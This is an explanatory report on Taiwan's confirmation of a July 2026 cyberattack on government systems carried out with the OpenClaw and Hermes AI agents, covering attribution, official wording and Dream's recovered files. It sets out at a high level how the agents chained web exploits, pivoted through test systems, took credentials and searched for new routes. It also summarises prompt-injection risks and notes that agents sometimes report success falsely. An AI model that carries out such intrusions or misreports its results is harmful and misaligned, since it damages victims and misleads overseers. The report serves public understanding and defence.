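# Taiwan's confirmation of the July 2026 AI-assisted cyberattack and its decision not to name a country

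## Background: Taiwan's cyber agencies and the three questions of attribution

On 13 August 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies in July using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. The ministry said the hackers were overseas but did not say in which country, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). A day earlier the Financial Times had reported that suspected Chinese hackers were behind an intrusion documented by Dream, an Israeli security company that had obtained the attackers' files.

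Taiwan's silence about China stands out given the dispute between them. Beijing claims sovereignty over the democratically governed island and is increasing military and political pressure on Taipei to accept that claim (Blanchard and Satter, Reuters, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Taiwan considers cyberattacks part of that pressure, and its National Security Council's 2025 security strategy lists Chinese state-backed hackers among the severe threats it faces (Taipei Times, 2025).

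### Who does what in Taiwan

Protecting government computers is a job for the cabinet, and within it for the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025), an agency that discovers an incident must report it to its own superior body and to the ministry. Later it must hand in an account of what it found and what it has corrected. If the incident is a major one, the ministry may send help and may, "when appropriate", publish the necessary information together with countermeasures. The article that grants this power does not mention identifying the attacker. (The Act also leaves military and intelligence agencies out of its definition of a government agency, so these reporting duties do not bind them.)

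Two bodies carry out most of Taiwan's practical cybersecurity work. One is the Administration for Cyber Security, an agency within the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Its Organization Act puts it in charge of carrying out national policy, running exercises and audits, and maintaining the system agencies use to detect and report incidents (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2022). On 7 April 2026, about three months before the attack, the ministry formally assigned it the handling of incident reports and the sharing of cybersecurity intelligence (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (April 2026)*, 2026). Agencies filed 67 incident reports that month, 18 of them as part of exercises.

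The National Institute of Cyber Security, which began work in January 2023, provides technical expertise and issued the alerts about the July attack. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Act for the Establishment of the National Institute of Cyber Security* (2022) makes it a public body outside the civil service, supervised by the ministry, and tasks it with helping agencies respond to major incidents. Its staff must still pass security vetting, and they need permission to leave the country during their employment and for three years after they resign. Since January 2024 the Institute has also run TWCERT/CC, Taiwan's computer emergency response team.

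A case in the April report illustrates the routine. The Institute warned an agency that one of its devices was in contact with a suspicious relay server. Investigators traced the problem to a contractor's new employee, who had installed an infected software package on a laptop. The report covers how the infection got in, how far it could have spread and what agencies should learn from it. It names the culprits, a North Korean group, only in its digest of foreign news, which cites a trade publication.

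Intelligence on foreign states belongs to a different chain of command. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, sits under the National Security Council and reports through it to the president. Taiwan's *Organic Law of the National Security Bureau* (1993) makes the Bureau responsible for the overall management of security and intelligence work, and for guiding and coordinating the police and the Justice Ministry's investigators in such matters. The Bureau publishes counts of Chinese cyberattacks, and in June 2026 it opened a website where Chinese nationals can submit information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's top intelligence agency launches PRC tip-off site* (2026).

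Criminal cases go to the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau. *Taiwan’s Intelligence Community*, an overview by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, describes the bureau as a hybrid of security service and law enforcement agency. The bureau investigates espionage, but it also has a cyber forensics laboratory and passes its findings to prosecutors, so some of its evidence has to meet the standards of a court.

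These bodies work together. During an earlier wave of attacks by international hacker groups, the ministry and the Administration activated a joint response with national security units, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government Continues to Strengthen Cybersecurity Joint Defense*. The ministry may therefore know more about an attacker than its own technicians could learn. But its legal job is to get systems protected and repaired, and a statement from the ministry is not a finding by Taiwan's intelligence services.

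### AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a series of actions towards a goal someone gives it and uses tools to carry them out. A simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent asked to book a trip can search for flights, log in to an account, pay, and try another airline if the payment fails.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that people use to run AI agents on their own computers and automate everyday tasks. In Taiwan it is nicknamed "lobster". Users can add extensions called skills, which let the agent book tickets or make videos, for example. Hermes is another free, open-source program for running agents. Dream reported finding both in the attackers' files. Neither was designed for hacking, and because anyone can download them, an investigator who finds a copy learns something about the attacker's method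 but very little about the attacker's nationality.

Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security had already warned about OpenClaw in a press release on 25 March 2026, *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026), whose title says that AI agents can become a security hole. The Administration was concerned about the design of such tools, not just individual bugs, because an agent has sweeping rights over the computer it runs on and works around the clock. The press release describes three risks. An agent reading a web page may obey an attacker's hidden instructions and delete files or change settings. A skill from a public download site may contain malicious code. An agent may also lose the safety rules its owner set at the start, because it can hold only a limited amount of text in view and compresses older material during a long run.

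The Administration therefore advised users to run the agent on a separate machine, give it its own accounts with as few rights as possible, and require a person to approve risky steps. It also advised them to inspect every skill before installing it and to write the safety rules into the file that the agent reloads each time it starts.

All of that advice treats the agent's owner as the likely victim. The July attackers instead used their own agents against other people's systems. The Administration had warned of this danger in May, saying that new AI models were making attacks cheaper and larger in scale, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats*.

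### Three questions in one word

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyberattack, and for whom. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 paper by the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, divides this into three questions: which machines the attack came from, which person launched it, and which party is ultimately responsible. Lin calls the responsible party the adversary, though a state that orders or pays for an attack is more often called its sponsor. The person who sets up and directs the attack is called the operator.

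A simplified version of Lin's example shows that the answers can lie in three different countries. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, but a man in Greece called George has taken control of it. George works for a Russian crime group, which is doing a favour for Russian intelligence. The machine is in the United States, the operator in Greece and the sponsor in Russia.

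In Lin's full version, the sponsor is much harder to identify. George is a Chinese citizen. The only link to the Russian state is a dinner at which an intelligence officer told his friend, the head of the crime group, that something at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble. Neither man mentioned hacking. Lin thinks a plausible case could be made against Greece, China, Russia or the crime group, and that choosing among them requires political judgment as well as facts.

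Each question also requires different evidence. To find the machines, investigators read the logs on the victim's system, which record the network address of the last computer in the chain. They ask the internet provider who was using that address, then examine that computer to find the one before it. Every step may require a warrant or a foreign government's help, and anonymity networks such as Tor, which route traffic through computers around the world, can stop investigators from tracing the attack further. A statement that an attack came from overseas may answer only this first question.

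Finding the machine does not establish who used it, since somebody else may have stolen George's password. To identify the operator, investigators gather weaker clues, such as a keyboard's language setting, malicious software that one group has favoured in the past, or a question posted in a hackers' forum a week before the break-in. Lin defines the operator as whoever presses the keys "or otherwise" sets the intrusion in motion. When an AI agent issues the commands, only the second half of that definition still fits, and one of the clues Lin lists, the rhythm of a person's typing, is of little use. There is still an operator to find, though. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

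The sponsor is the hardest to establish, and computer evidence alone cannot do it. Lin compares the problem with a missile fired from a foreign warship. By international convention, a state is responsible for its armed forces, so if the captain acted without orders, his government must show that he did. No comparable settled rule covers hackers.

Two Taiwanese cases show the difference between an operator and a sponsor. In 2023 the Investigation Bureau identified a Chinese man in his twenties as the prime suspect in the sale of personal data on some 23 million Taiwanese (Taipei Times, 2023). He had offered the data on a hackers' marketplace for US$5,000. This finding concerned an operator, and his nationality does not make the Chinese state his sponsor. In 2020 the bureau had gone further, linking hacking groups to the Chinese government and blaming them for attacks on at least ten Taiwanese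 agencies (Taipei Times, 2020).

Lin's example of an attempt to answer all three questions at once is a 2013 report by the American security company Mandiant on a group it called APT1. Mandiant traced much of the group's traffic to network addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It profiled several individual hackers, though it was much less sure of their real names. It identified the likely sponsor as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, because the unit had a similar mission and resources, worked in the same part of Shanghai, and recruited people with the right skills. Mandiant had high confidence in this conclusion but conceded that some other secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers could, in principle, have run the whole campaign from right next to the unit.

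### What "high confidence" means

Analysts usually grade such judgments as low, moderate or high confidence. The security company Sophos defines high confidence to mean that several good sources agree, few gaps remain, and the analysts have considered other explanations and see little room for deception. A high-confidence judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but doesn't have enough support for the higher grade. Analysts generally use low confidence when their information is fragmentary or its source is doubtful.

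*ICD 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard for US intelligence analysts, requires them to explain both how likely something is (probability) and how far they trust the basis for saying so (confidence). An analyst might think a Chinese group was very likely behind an attack on Taiwan simply because Chinese groups attack Taiwan so often, but hold that view with low confidence because nothing recovered from the attack supports it. The standard also tells analysts to weigh possible deception by the other side, which in a cyberattack includes false flags, or evidence planted to make the attack look like someone else's work.

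The National Intelligence University found that most US intelligence organisations use the same three confidence levels but disagree about the criteria, because the standard never defined them. Two organisations can both report moderate confidence and mean rather different things, so the confidence level is of limited use to a reader who cannot also see the evidence.

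## How the attack became public

The attack took place in the first days of July 2026, but the public did not learn of it until 12 August, almost six weeks later.

### The sequence of events

Dream dates the intrusion to 1–4 July, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the American security company Tenable. The Taipei Times wrote in an editorial that the agents attacked in twelve waves over those four days.

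In July, the ministry's monitoring units found an abnormal attack on government agencies, and from 20 July the National Institute of Cyber Security sent out a series of warnings, according to the ministry's account in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The warnings are the first sign of a government response. Dream also told a government what it had found, but the company would say only that it was an "Asia-Pacific" country, and the press reports do not say when this happened.

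On Wednesday 12 August, Dream published its findings in a blog post about an unnamed government in Asia. The Financial Times, which Blanchard and Satter describe as the first media outlet Dream briefed, reported the same day that the victim was Taiwan. Chinese-language media picked up the story within hours. *傳中國駭客殺進台灣 首見「 AI全程自主網攻」入侵政府系統*, from ETTV America, a Chinese-language broadcaster in California, is timestamped 2:25 a.m. on 12 August, presumably Californian time, which would be 5:25 p.m. in Taipei.

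The ministry's statement followed on the morning of 13 August. At 5:57 a.m. Newtalk posted a Central News Agency dispatch in which the ministry was still declining to comment. The statement was out by 10:18 a.m. Taipei time, the time stamp on a copy of Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026). The ministry went from declining to comment to confirming the attack in less than a day, mostly overnight.

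### How the Financial Times identified Taiwan

Dream has not named the victim. It cited company policy when the Financial Times asked, according to Newtalk's Central News Agency dispatch, *金融時報：疑與中國有關駭客利用自主AI工具 入侵台灣政府網站* (2026). It again declined to name the government when Reuters asked, and refused to share its data. Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) covered Dream's research on 13 August without naming a country.

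One person, whom the Financial Times described only as familiar with the matter, identified Taiwan as the target. The source could have been someone at Dream, a Taiwanese official or a third party who had seen the files. A single anonymous source is weak evidence when Dream, which did the research, won't confirm the target. But the stolen material offered some support. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the data was in traditional Chinese, a script that government systems use almost exclusively in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Dream also reported that the attack had reached a nuclear safety agency, which fits Taiwan better than Hong Kong or Macau.

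Some later accounts read as if Dream had named Taiwan. Blanchard and Satter, for example, write that Dream described the theft of personnel records from "Taiwan's justice ministry", but report in the next paragraph that Dream would not name the government. Most likely, Dream described a justice ministry and the reporters took the country's name from the Financial Times.

The ministry then largely settled the matter by confirming that hackers using OpenClaw had attacked Taiwanese government agencies in July. In 謝's account of the press release, the ministry does not mention Dream, so it did not expressly say that the two attacks were the same. But *資通安全網路月報* (2026), the monthly security bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that hackers used both OpenClaw and Hermes against government websites in July, and these are the two programs Dream found. Two separate groups could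 have attacked the same government with the same pair of tools in the same month, but a single attack is much more likely.

### From "no comment" to confirmation

The Financial Times had asked the ministry about the attack before publishing. A spokesperson declined to comment, citing confidentiality, and said that any incident involving government agencies or critical infrastructure would go through the established reporting and response procedures. Speaking in general terms, the spokesperson said that hackers' methods were becoming more varied and that AI had changed the nature of security incidents. AI agents, the spokesperson added, automate attacks and are also a new weak point for defenders.

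It is not clear what kind of confidentiality the spokesperson meant. In the Central News Agency's Chinese version, the ministry declined because the matter involved secrets. ETTV America refers to a principle of keeping security incidents confidential, which would cover even minor ones. Both are Chinese translations of an English article, so the translators may have introduced the difference. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Tools To Target Taiwan*, a report by Wang and LaMattina for the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus, mentions only "confidentiality issues".

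The spokesperson had neither confirmed nor denied the attack, so the statement of 13 August did not contradict the earlier answer, but it did disclose at least part of what had been kept confidential. The introduction on TaiwanPlus's page reports that the ministry said it detected the attacks in July and has finished investigating their origins, but in the transcript below, the ministry still declines to comment.

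The ministry does not appear to have explained the change. It said in its statement that it had finished investigating the source, methods and extent of the attack and that the affected agencies had dealt with it, and it may have preferred to wait until then to speak. But the investigation is unlikely to have reached that point in the few hours after the Financial Times published. It seems more likely that the investigation was already complete, or nearly so, and that the article left the ministry little to gain from further silence. Focus Taiwan presents the statement as following the newspaper's report, but that order of events does not establish the ministry's reasons. The Cyber Security Management Act would have allowed the ministry to publish earlier.

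The ministry doesn't seem to have become much more forthcoming after the statement. Its senior officials met five days later, on 18 August. The public minutes, *數位發展部第27次主管會議紀錄* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026), summarise the month's work by the Administration and the Institute. They list audits of contractors, a competition to find software flaws and new rules for officials who take devices abroad, but don't mention the attack or the July warnings. The public version leaves out the discussion items and the minister's instructions, so it is weak evidence of what the officials talked about.

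### Who detected the attack first

The Financial Times credited Dream with having "first identified the intrusion", according to its opening lines, reproduced in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack*. Many others repeated this. Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, calls Dream the firm that "first discovered the attack", and TechRadar and the Taipei Times say much the same. These are probably not independent findings, since TechRadar and the Taipei Times were summarising the Financial Times and Liu drew on Dream's own account.

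The ministry said its own monitors found the attack in July. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭* (14 August), took this to mean that the ministry had known about the attack well before the news broke. The ministry did not claim to have found the attack first, or say on which day in July its monitors noticed it.

Both accounts can be true, because Dream and the ministry were probably looking at different evidence. Dream told Reuters it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace", meaning the files the attackers had worked from. A company could find those without access to Taiwan's networks. The ministry monitors the systems under attack, and could have seen the intrusion without knowing the files existed.

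The public accounts omit the day Dream found the files and the day the monitors raised the alarm, so it is unclear who detected the attack first. The date Dream notified Taiwan matters even more. If Dream did so before 20 July, its tip may have prompted the Institute's warnings. If it did so later, the ministry must have learned of the attack another way, most likely through its own monitoring.

The monthly bulletin slightly supports the ministry's case because it lists the OpenClaw and Hermes attacks among July's discoveries. The bulletin has no publication date, but the ministry cannot have finished it before 31 July, because it describes a guide that the Administration released that day. If it came out before 12 August, the ministry knew about both programs before Dream's findings were public, though it could still have received a private tip. If it came out later, the mention of Hermes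 may come from Dream.

Both parties also have an interest in the answer. Dream sells its technology to governments, so being first to find an attack like this is good advertising. The ministry is responsible for protecting the agencies the hackers broke into, and would not want to have learned of the break-in from a foreign company. Dream's claim to have been first is unproven, and on the public evidence the ministry knew by 20 July, assuming the warnings concerned this attack, as the ministry says they did.

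### The sixteen days before the first warning

According to the Chinese text of the press release, as 謝 reports it, the monitors found the attack in July and the Institute issued alerts from the 20th onwards. Some English-language reports mistakenly give 20 July as the start of the attack. HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, an excerpt from a Guardian story, reports that the ministry detected an attack "which began on 20 July". Reuters put the discovery and the alerts in one sentence, with "beginning July 20" between them, and a hurried reader could easily take that as the date the attack began.

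The error matters because it hides a delay. The activity Dream describes ended on 4 July, and the first warning went out sixteen days later. The ministry said that it had begun investigating and responding immediately, but its account leaves unclear when the monitors noticed the intrusion. If they noticed it while it was under way, the Institute took more than two weeks to alert other agencies. If they noticed it on 19 July, the warning was prompt but the monitoring was slow.

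There are also more innocent explanations. Dream reconstructed four days of activity from the files it recovered, but the hackers may have continued after those files end, and the warnings could have been a response to that later activity. Investigators may also have needed time to recognise that intrusions at several agencies were connected, particularly if each looked like an ordinary break-in.

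On 9 July, five days after the activity in Dream's files ended, a committee meeting of the government's national cybersecurity council discussed how to respond to threats from frontier AI models, according to the minutes of 18 August. The minutes contain nothing connecting this discussion to the attack, so they don't show that officials already knew about it. The Administration had been warning about AI-driven attacks since May, so the subject would probably have been on the agenda anyway. The committee also heard reports on the previous year's work, which suggests a routine meeting more than an emergency one.

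### Whether anything was public before 12 August

No public copy of the Institute's July warnings about the attack has come to light. That is slightly surprising, because the Institute sends such alerts through a national information-sharing centre to agencies and universities, and some recipients post them on their own websites. The Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology (STUST) does so regularly. STUST's *【資安漏洞預警】微軟釋出115年7月份安全性更新* (2026), posted on 29 July, passes on an alert from the same channel, but it concerns Microsoft's monthly security updates. The Institute may have sent the warnings about the attack only to the agencies at risk, or recipients may have been told not to share them.

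STUST's *【資安訊息】因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026), an alert from the end of August, gives some idea of what such a warning looks like. It tells agencies to list every idle website, every test or backup system that should not be reachable from the internet, and any old equipment that can no longer receive security updates. They have one month to shut these down, move them to an internal network or isolate them. The alert mentions "incidents" involving AI without naming any, but the ministry had said on 13 August that the hackers used backup and test systems as stepping stones, so the July attack was very likely one of the reasons for the alert.

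Taiwanese journalists do not seem to have had the story before the Financial Times. ETTV America, the Central News Agency and SETN all credited the British newspaper, and none mentioned earlier reporting of its own. The ministry's monthly bulletin reported the attack in a single sentence on its tenth page. If the bulletin came out in the first days of August, the ministry disclosed the attack before Dream did.

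## What the ministry confirmed and what it left out

The statement of 13 August is four short paragraphs long. 謝's article in Newtalk seems to reproduce the Chinese text almost word for word, since the passages that Reuters translated match it closely. The Chinese wording matters because several English versions are firmer than the original.

### The attack as the ministry described it

The ministry vaguely described the July incident as an "abnormal attack" (異常攻擊) on government agencies. The ministry's monthly statistics sort incidents by type, and the most common type in July was unlawful intrusion (非法入侵), which means that someone got in. The statement, however, mentioned only an attack and "affected units" (受影響單位), a phrase that could also cover an agency whose website just slowed down.

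The ministry then described a method that combined hackers' own work with attacks assisted by "AI agents such as OpenClaw". Reuters translated the human part as "manual operations" in a report carried by the American radio station WDEZ. The Chinese phrase (駭客操作) means only that hackers were operating something, so it would also fit a person who did little more than give the agents instructions. Still, the ministry described the AI as assisting (輔助), whereas Dream called the attack autonomous.

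According to the ministry, such agents can quickly link several attack techniques and use secondary systems as stepping stones, which makes attacks fast, cheap and large in scale. Its examples of secondary systems were test systems and standby systems, which take over when the main system fails. To use a stepping stone, attackers break into a poorly guarded machine and work from there towards better-protected ones.

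This is the closest the ministry came to saying that the hackers had entered government systems, and it's less definite than it looks in translation. The Chinese sentence starts with what AI agents *can* do (可) and continues to the stepping stones without a new subject. Read strictly, it describes what the technology can do, not what happened in Taiwan. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* uses the past tense, saying that the agents "used backup and test systems as pivot points". That is probably right, because the ministry's sentence comes directly after the results of the investigation, and it would be odd to single out standby and test systems there unless investigators had found that hackers had misused them.

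The ministry also said that the affected units had finished dealing with the attack one after another (陸續處理完成). This implies that there was more than one unit, but not that they handled the attack well. An agency could have lost its personnel files, reset its passwords, and still have finished dealing with the attack. Blanchard and Satter's version adds that the units "successfully" handled it, a word with no equivalent in the Chinese.

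### "Overseas" and "source"

The ministry said that the wave of attacks had "clear characteristics of an overseas source" (明顯境外來源特徵). The word for overseas, 境外, literally means "outside the territory", and the ministry's own usage shows that it can include China. The minutes of 18 August from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs list new rules for officials who take devices abroad. The title of those rules adds mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau in brackets after "going abroad", because Taiwanese law does not class them as foreign countries. The description below the title uses 境外 for all the destinations. The word could therefore refer to an attacker from China or from anywhere else outside Taiwan.

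The ministry's reference to clear characteristics of an overseas source doesn't strictly exclude a Taiwanese attacker. A hacker in Taipei who rented a server in Singapore would produce an attack with those characteristics. The ministry did not say what the characteristics were. They could be network addresses, rented servers, the language of the hackers' files or the hours they worked, and these differ a great deal in how much they reveal about a person. "Clear" describes how visible the signs were. The ministry gave no level of confidence and did not estimate how likely any particular culprit was.

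Many news reports applied the word "overseas" to the hackers, but in the body of the ministry's statement, as reported by Newtalk, it describes the source of the attack. Focus Taiwan wrote of "overseas hackers", as did Newtalk in its headline. That wording describes the operator, while the statement's describes only the machines, and neither identifies a sponsor.

The word "source" is also ambiguous. The ministry said it had finished investigating the attack's source, methods and scope of impact. "Source" could mean the machines the commands came from, which would make this a routine technical result, or the people responsible, which would mean the ministry knows who did it and withheld the name. Reuters translated the word as "sources", which suggests machines, but Chinese nouns do not normally show number, so the plural is the translator's choice.

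The technical reading seems more likely, though the text does not settle whether the ministry knows who was responsible. An incident investigator would ordinarily be expected to report the source, methods and scope, and the ministry's legal task is to repair systems. If the ministry had identified the culprit, it would also have had little need to mention "characteristics" of an overseas source, although it might have chosen exactly these words to keep the culprit's identity secret. The investigation could also have finished without identifying anyone, since investigators can follow a trail to a rented server, find that it goes no further, and close the file.

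### What is missing

*Taiwan* (2026), an agency report published in the Austrian newspaper Kurier on the day of the confirmation, noted that the ministry had not said which agencies were hit or whether the hackers had stolen data. It also noted that the ministry had not mentioned China, which Taiwan regularly accuses of hacking.

The ministry also did not name a hacking group. It did not say how many agencies, accounts or records were involved, or when the attack took place. It did not explain how the hackers first got in or describe any harm. It did not mention Dream or Dream's figures, which were in newspapers around the world that morning.

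Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has since filled one of these gaps, at least partly, though few people seem to have noticed. In its single sentence about the attack in the July bulletin, the ministry reported that the hackers had broken into a cloud service and caused a data leak. The statement that the press was reading did not include this acknowledgment. The ministry did not say whose data was leaked, how much there was, or which agency used the service.

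The table sets the two official texts beside Dream's account as Kurier and others reported it.

| | Statement of 13 August | July bulletin | Dream's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Discovered in July | July | 1–4 July |
| Target | Government agencies | Government websites, including a cloud service | 21 government networks, a nuclear regulator and at least seven energy companies |
| Tools | "AI agents such as OpenClaw" | OpenClaw, Hermes and similar programs | OpenClaw and Hermes |
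| Data | Not mentioned | A data leak, size not given | At least 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records |
| Origin | Overseas | Not mentioned | An operator probably connected with China |

The bulletin also gives some idea of how the hackers got in. They exploited three well-known kinds of weakness that individual websites already had. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. In path traversal, the attacker changes a file's address to reach files outside the public folder. In arbitrary file download, the site lets a visitor download any file they request.

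None of this is unusual. A government exercise had found comparable faults the month before, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026). Some agency websites let visitors download files without logging in, and testers got into several contractor-run sites by guessing the default administrator password. These may not be the sites that the hackers attacked in July, but the findings show that Taiwanese government websites had ordinary mistakes for agents to find that summer.

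The monthly statistics are little help in judging the size of the attack, which Dream described as the first of its kind. Agencies filed 145 incident reports in July, 62 of them from exercises, and 187 in June, 104 of them from exercises. The number of reports of real incidents was therefore 83 in both months.

These figures are weak evidence that the attack was small. An agency can presumably file one report for an incident that affects dozens of accounts, so Dream's 85 accounts might have produced only a handful of reports. Some agencies may also not have noticed and reported the intrusion until August. But the figures do make it less likely that scores more agencies than usual discovered break-ins in July.

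### How far this confirms Dream's account

News organisations generally treated the statement as confirmation of Dream's research. SETN, for example, wrote that the ministry had confirmed "that" attack (該起), meaning the one Dream had just described. The ministry did not put it that way, but its phrasing points in the same direction. It wrote of "this" abnormal attack on government agencies (此次), without first explaining which attack it meant. On the morning after the Financial Times story, readers could only have had one in mind. (此次 is also a stock phrase in Taiwanese press releases, so it would be unwise to rest too much on it.)

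If there was only one attack, the two official texts together support a fair amount of what Dream reported. Hackers attacked Taiwanese government systems in July, they used both of the programs Dream found, and data leaked. These points come from the ministry, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Dream.

The other claims still come only from Dream. The ministry has not confirmed the 85 accounts, the 2,500 personnel records, the 21 networks or the four-day duration. It has not said that the hackers reached the justice ministry or the nuclear regulator. It spoke only of government agencies, so either the attack never reached the energy companies or the ministry chose not to discuss them. Nor has it supported Dream's view that the operator was probably connected with China. It placed the source only outside Taiwan, which includes China and the rest of the world.

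The ministry did not correct Dream's figures, but that is only weak evidence that they were roughly right. The figures were embarrassing, so the ministry had a reason to correct them if they were badly wrong. To do so, however, it would have had to publish its own figures, which it evidently did not want to do.

### The government's response

The ministry said that the government had already drawn up guidelines for protecting against new threats from AI, and was strengthening its monitoring of agencies' systems and the sharing of intelligence between them. It said it would use what it had learned about the attack to improve defences, and would keep watching for other possible routes of attack. That last promise seems slightly inconsistent with its claim that it had finished investigating the scope. Presumably the ministry had accounted for the routes it knew about and could not rule out others.

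It did not say which guidelines it meant, and the published ones it might have meant do not fit well. The advice on OpenClaw is for people who run agents themselves. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026) also opens with an article on that topic. The Administration's guide of 31 July is for non-technical staff at businesses. It covers six common emergencies, including ransomware, phishing and stolen accounts, but not attacks by AI agents.

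The rules on repairing software flaws that the Ministry of Digital Affairs promised in its June report would be a closer match. They would require organisations to install fixes quickly or put other protections in place. The ministry promised them after the vice premier told the July meeting of the national cybersecurity council that AI should be used in defence, because AI models can now find flaws and launch attacks so fast. The rules had not yet appeared when the ministry wrote the report. Either it issued them by mid-August or the statement refers to something else, possibly a document that only agencies have seen.

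Agencies already share intelligence by reporting signs of hostile activity, and after analysis the government sends back advice on what to watch for and block. The system collected 73,650 items in July, about 16,000 fewer than in June. More than half concerned information gathering, such as scanning a network for weak points or tricking staff into revealing information, and 9 per cent concerned intrusions. The ministry did not say what it would add to this arrangement.

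The most concrete measure was the late-August alert that STUST reposted, which set a one-month deadline for shutting down or isolating exposed systems. Besides the test and standby systems mentioned in the statement, it explicitly covers cloud systems, where the July leak occurred, and jump hosts, which administrators log in to first to reach other machines. Agencies had to close unneeded services and ports and report the results to their own chief information security officers. If they complied, the alert probably did more to prevent a repeat than anything in the statement.

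### Later official statements

Neither the 18 August minutes nor the July bulletin adds anything about the attack's origin. The bulletin describes the hackers' tools and methods but does not use the word "overseas". The Taipei Times reported a suspected link to China in its 21 August editorial, but it cited the ministry only as saying that the attack had originated overseas.

The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, was one of two senior officials who spoke publicly about AI and hacking in November. Opening an international security conference in Taipei on 4 November, Lin said that government networks face about 2.8 million attempted intrusions a day and that AI was making attacks more automated and larger in scale, according to *數發部：台灣政府網路每日平均遭受約280萬次入侵嘗試* (謝, 2026). Lin set out three lines of defence: using AI to protect systems, securing the semiconductor supply chain, and cutting unnecessary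 network connections. The last repeats an idea from the August alert. In this account, Lin did not mention the July attack or say which country the attempts came from. In January, by contrast, the National Security Bureau had published a similar daily figure for critical infrastructure and attributed those attacks to China (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Eight days later, Chou Chih-ho, deputy head of the Administration for Cyber Security, took questions at a cabinet press conference. According to *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩* (謝, 2026), Chou said that AI-assisted hackers had recently hit more than ten companies, leaking about 8 million personal records, and that Japan and South Korea had also had incidents. Chou did not name a country behind the attacks, and the article does not mention the July attack.

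Chou was much more open about victims than the ministry had been in August. Chou discussed incidents at two named public bodies, Taipei's Geotechnical Engineering Office and the foreign ministry's Bureau of Consular Affairs. Chou also confirmed that hackers had broken into the Bureau's website system and that some personal data had leaked. The ministry therefore has no general rule against naming an agency or admitting a leak. Press coverage can't fully explain the difference either, because by 13 August the press had already reported that the July hackers took personnel records from the justice ministry.

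Chou also pointed out that agencies covered by the Cyber Security Management Act must report an incident within an hour. If they followed that rule in July, the ministry has a dated report from every agency that noticed the attack and could have said how many agencies did.

The cabinet, the legislature, the National Security Bureau or one of the agencies named in the press may have said more about the July attack since then. The ministry's own documents and these two November appearances give no origin more specific than "overseas".

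## What the recovered files show about the intrusion

Dream reconstructed the intrusion from a single archive of about 160 megabytes, containing 1,395 files from the attackers' agents. It published its account in a blog post titled "Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia".

### The archive

According to SecureWorld, the archive contains status reports, analyses of the targets, logs of the agents' decisions and data taken from the victims. Dream could therefore read the attackers' plans, including the ones that failed, whereas investigators of a break-in often have to infer the attacker's aims from traces on the victim's systems.

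CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the archive was online and that Dream discovered the operation through it. TechRadar adds that Dream was doing routine monitoring of criminal activity at the time. SecureWorld says Dream found the files while investigating the campaign, which suggests the company already knew about the attack, but that is probably loose wording. None of the three explains where the archive was, whether anyone could open it, or why the hackers left it there. They may have been careless. Tenable notes that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in July that an unrelated Hermes user had accidentally exposed a whole workspace.

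The files support some claims better than others. If the archive holds thousands of personnel records, someone took them from somewhere, and the victim can check whether they are genuine. Passwords are harder for Dream to verify, because it would have had to log in to a government system to test them. The agents' status reports call for the most caution, since AI agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

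### Twelve waves in four days

The agents attacked in twelve waves between 1 and 4 July. Up to eight of them worked at once, each on its own target or technique. They began with one government portal and used information it made public to identify 21 government systems and work out how they were linked.

The attackers then obtained working passwords for 85 employee accounts. All but one of these accounts also let them into internal systems, according to SecureWorld. The attackers took at least 2,564 personnel records, a figure that most reports round to 2,500. The records included employees' names, departments and account identifiers, according to CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers*.

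Dream was most struck by how the system chose between possible routes. One score measured how sure the agents were of a particular finding, and another estimated how likely a whole sequence of steps was to succeed. The scores changed as new evidence came in, and the agents moved to whichever route looked best. When a route failed, the system sent another agent to look for alternatives online. In these searches, labelled "Learning Cycles" in the logs, agents looked through public databases of software flaws, code-sharing sites and published security research for methods that suited the target. The next wave used what they found.

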